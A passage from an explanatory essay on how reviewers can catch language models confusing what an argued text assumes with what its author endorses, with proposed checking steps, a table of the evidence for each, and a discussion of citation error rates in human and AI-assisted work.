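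A model can draft these entries, but the reviewer should ask what the author's position is separately from whether that position is correct. The reviewer could first ask, "What does the author conclude about wage subsidies, and which passage shows this?" and later, preferably in a new conversation, "Is that conclusion correct?"

The reviewer should then read the original argument for every claim whose entry, if changed, would change the review's conclusion. In the review with a six-to-six tie, changing any entry would break the tie, so every paper needs checking. If the review had counted 30 papers for and four against, 13 would have to be on the wrong side for the true count to be a tie, so checking a sample might be enough.

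Short links can free up time for this. At the speeds Guan measured, they would cut the time needed to check 200 claims from 103 minutes to 30. That saves enough time for five minutes of reading for each of the 14 most important claims.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but mostly on simpler tasks:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put the frame in a labelled field | Partly tested. Labelled doubts survived shortening better than bracketed ones in Kwon's experiment, which did not include suppositions. |
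| Record the holder and scope | Reasonable. FactBank's trained annotators labelled the positions of different sources consistently, but models did poorly at matching those labels. |
| Link to the exact passage | Tested for checking speed by Guan, but not for finding endorsement errors. |
| Ask about the position separately from the truth | Partly tested. Forbidding fact-checking helped models report users' false beliefs, but the tests used single sentences. |
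| Read the argument behind the most important claims | Reasonable, but untested as a way of reducing endorsement errors in reviews. |

Simply asking the model to be accurate is not a safe substitute, since that request made most models overgeneralize more often.

### When to rely on current tools

The first argument for relying on these tools is that people often make mistakes too. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations in medical publications misrepresent their source and that 8.0 percent do so seriously. They found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s. Guan's checkers judged 11 percent of CAMS's claims to be less than fully supported. These figures show that human citation is a low standard in some fields, but not that CAMS is more accurate than a medical researcher, because they come from different kinds of text and different tests.

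A model can also cover papers that a reviewer would otherwise never open. Newer models report other people's false beliefs almost as reliably as their true ones, and many of the worst results in earlier tests came from models that had to answer without reasoning first. Someone who uses a model to find papers and passages, then reads those passages in context, gets much of the benefit with little risk of confusing what an argument assumes with what its author endorses.

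Researchers have reason to be cautious because a low overall error rate is weak evidence that a model rarely makes endorsement errors. A model may be right about nearly every result in a set of experimental papers and still be wrong about a philosopher's position. Links to sources can also lead researchers to trust an answer more than they should. In a survey described in Elsevier's *Why AI literacy for researchers is the new essential skillset*, 59 percent of researchers said they trusted AI tools more when the tools cited references automatically.

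Mistakes by one model may also be harder to correct than mistakes by many people. Two reviewers who read a paper themselves may misread it in different ways, and comparing their notes can reveal the mistakes. If both use the same model, they may receive the same wrong summary and take their agreement as confirmation. When a text argues at length from premises its author may not hold, at least one reviewer should work out the author's position before seeing the model's answer.
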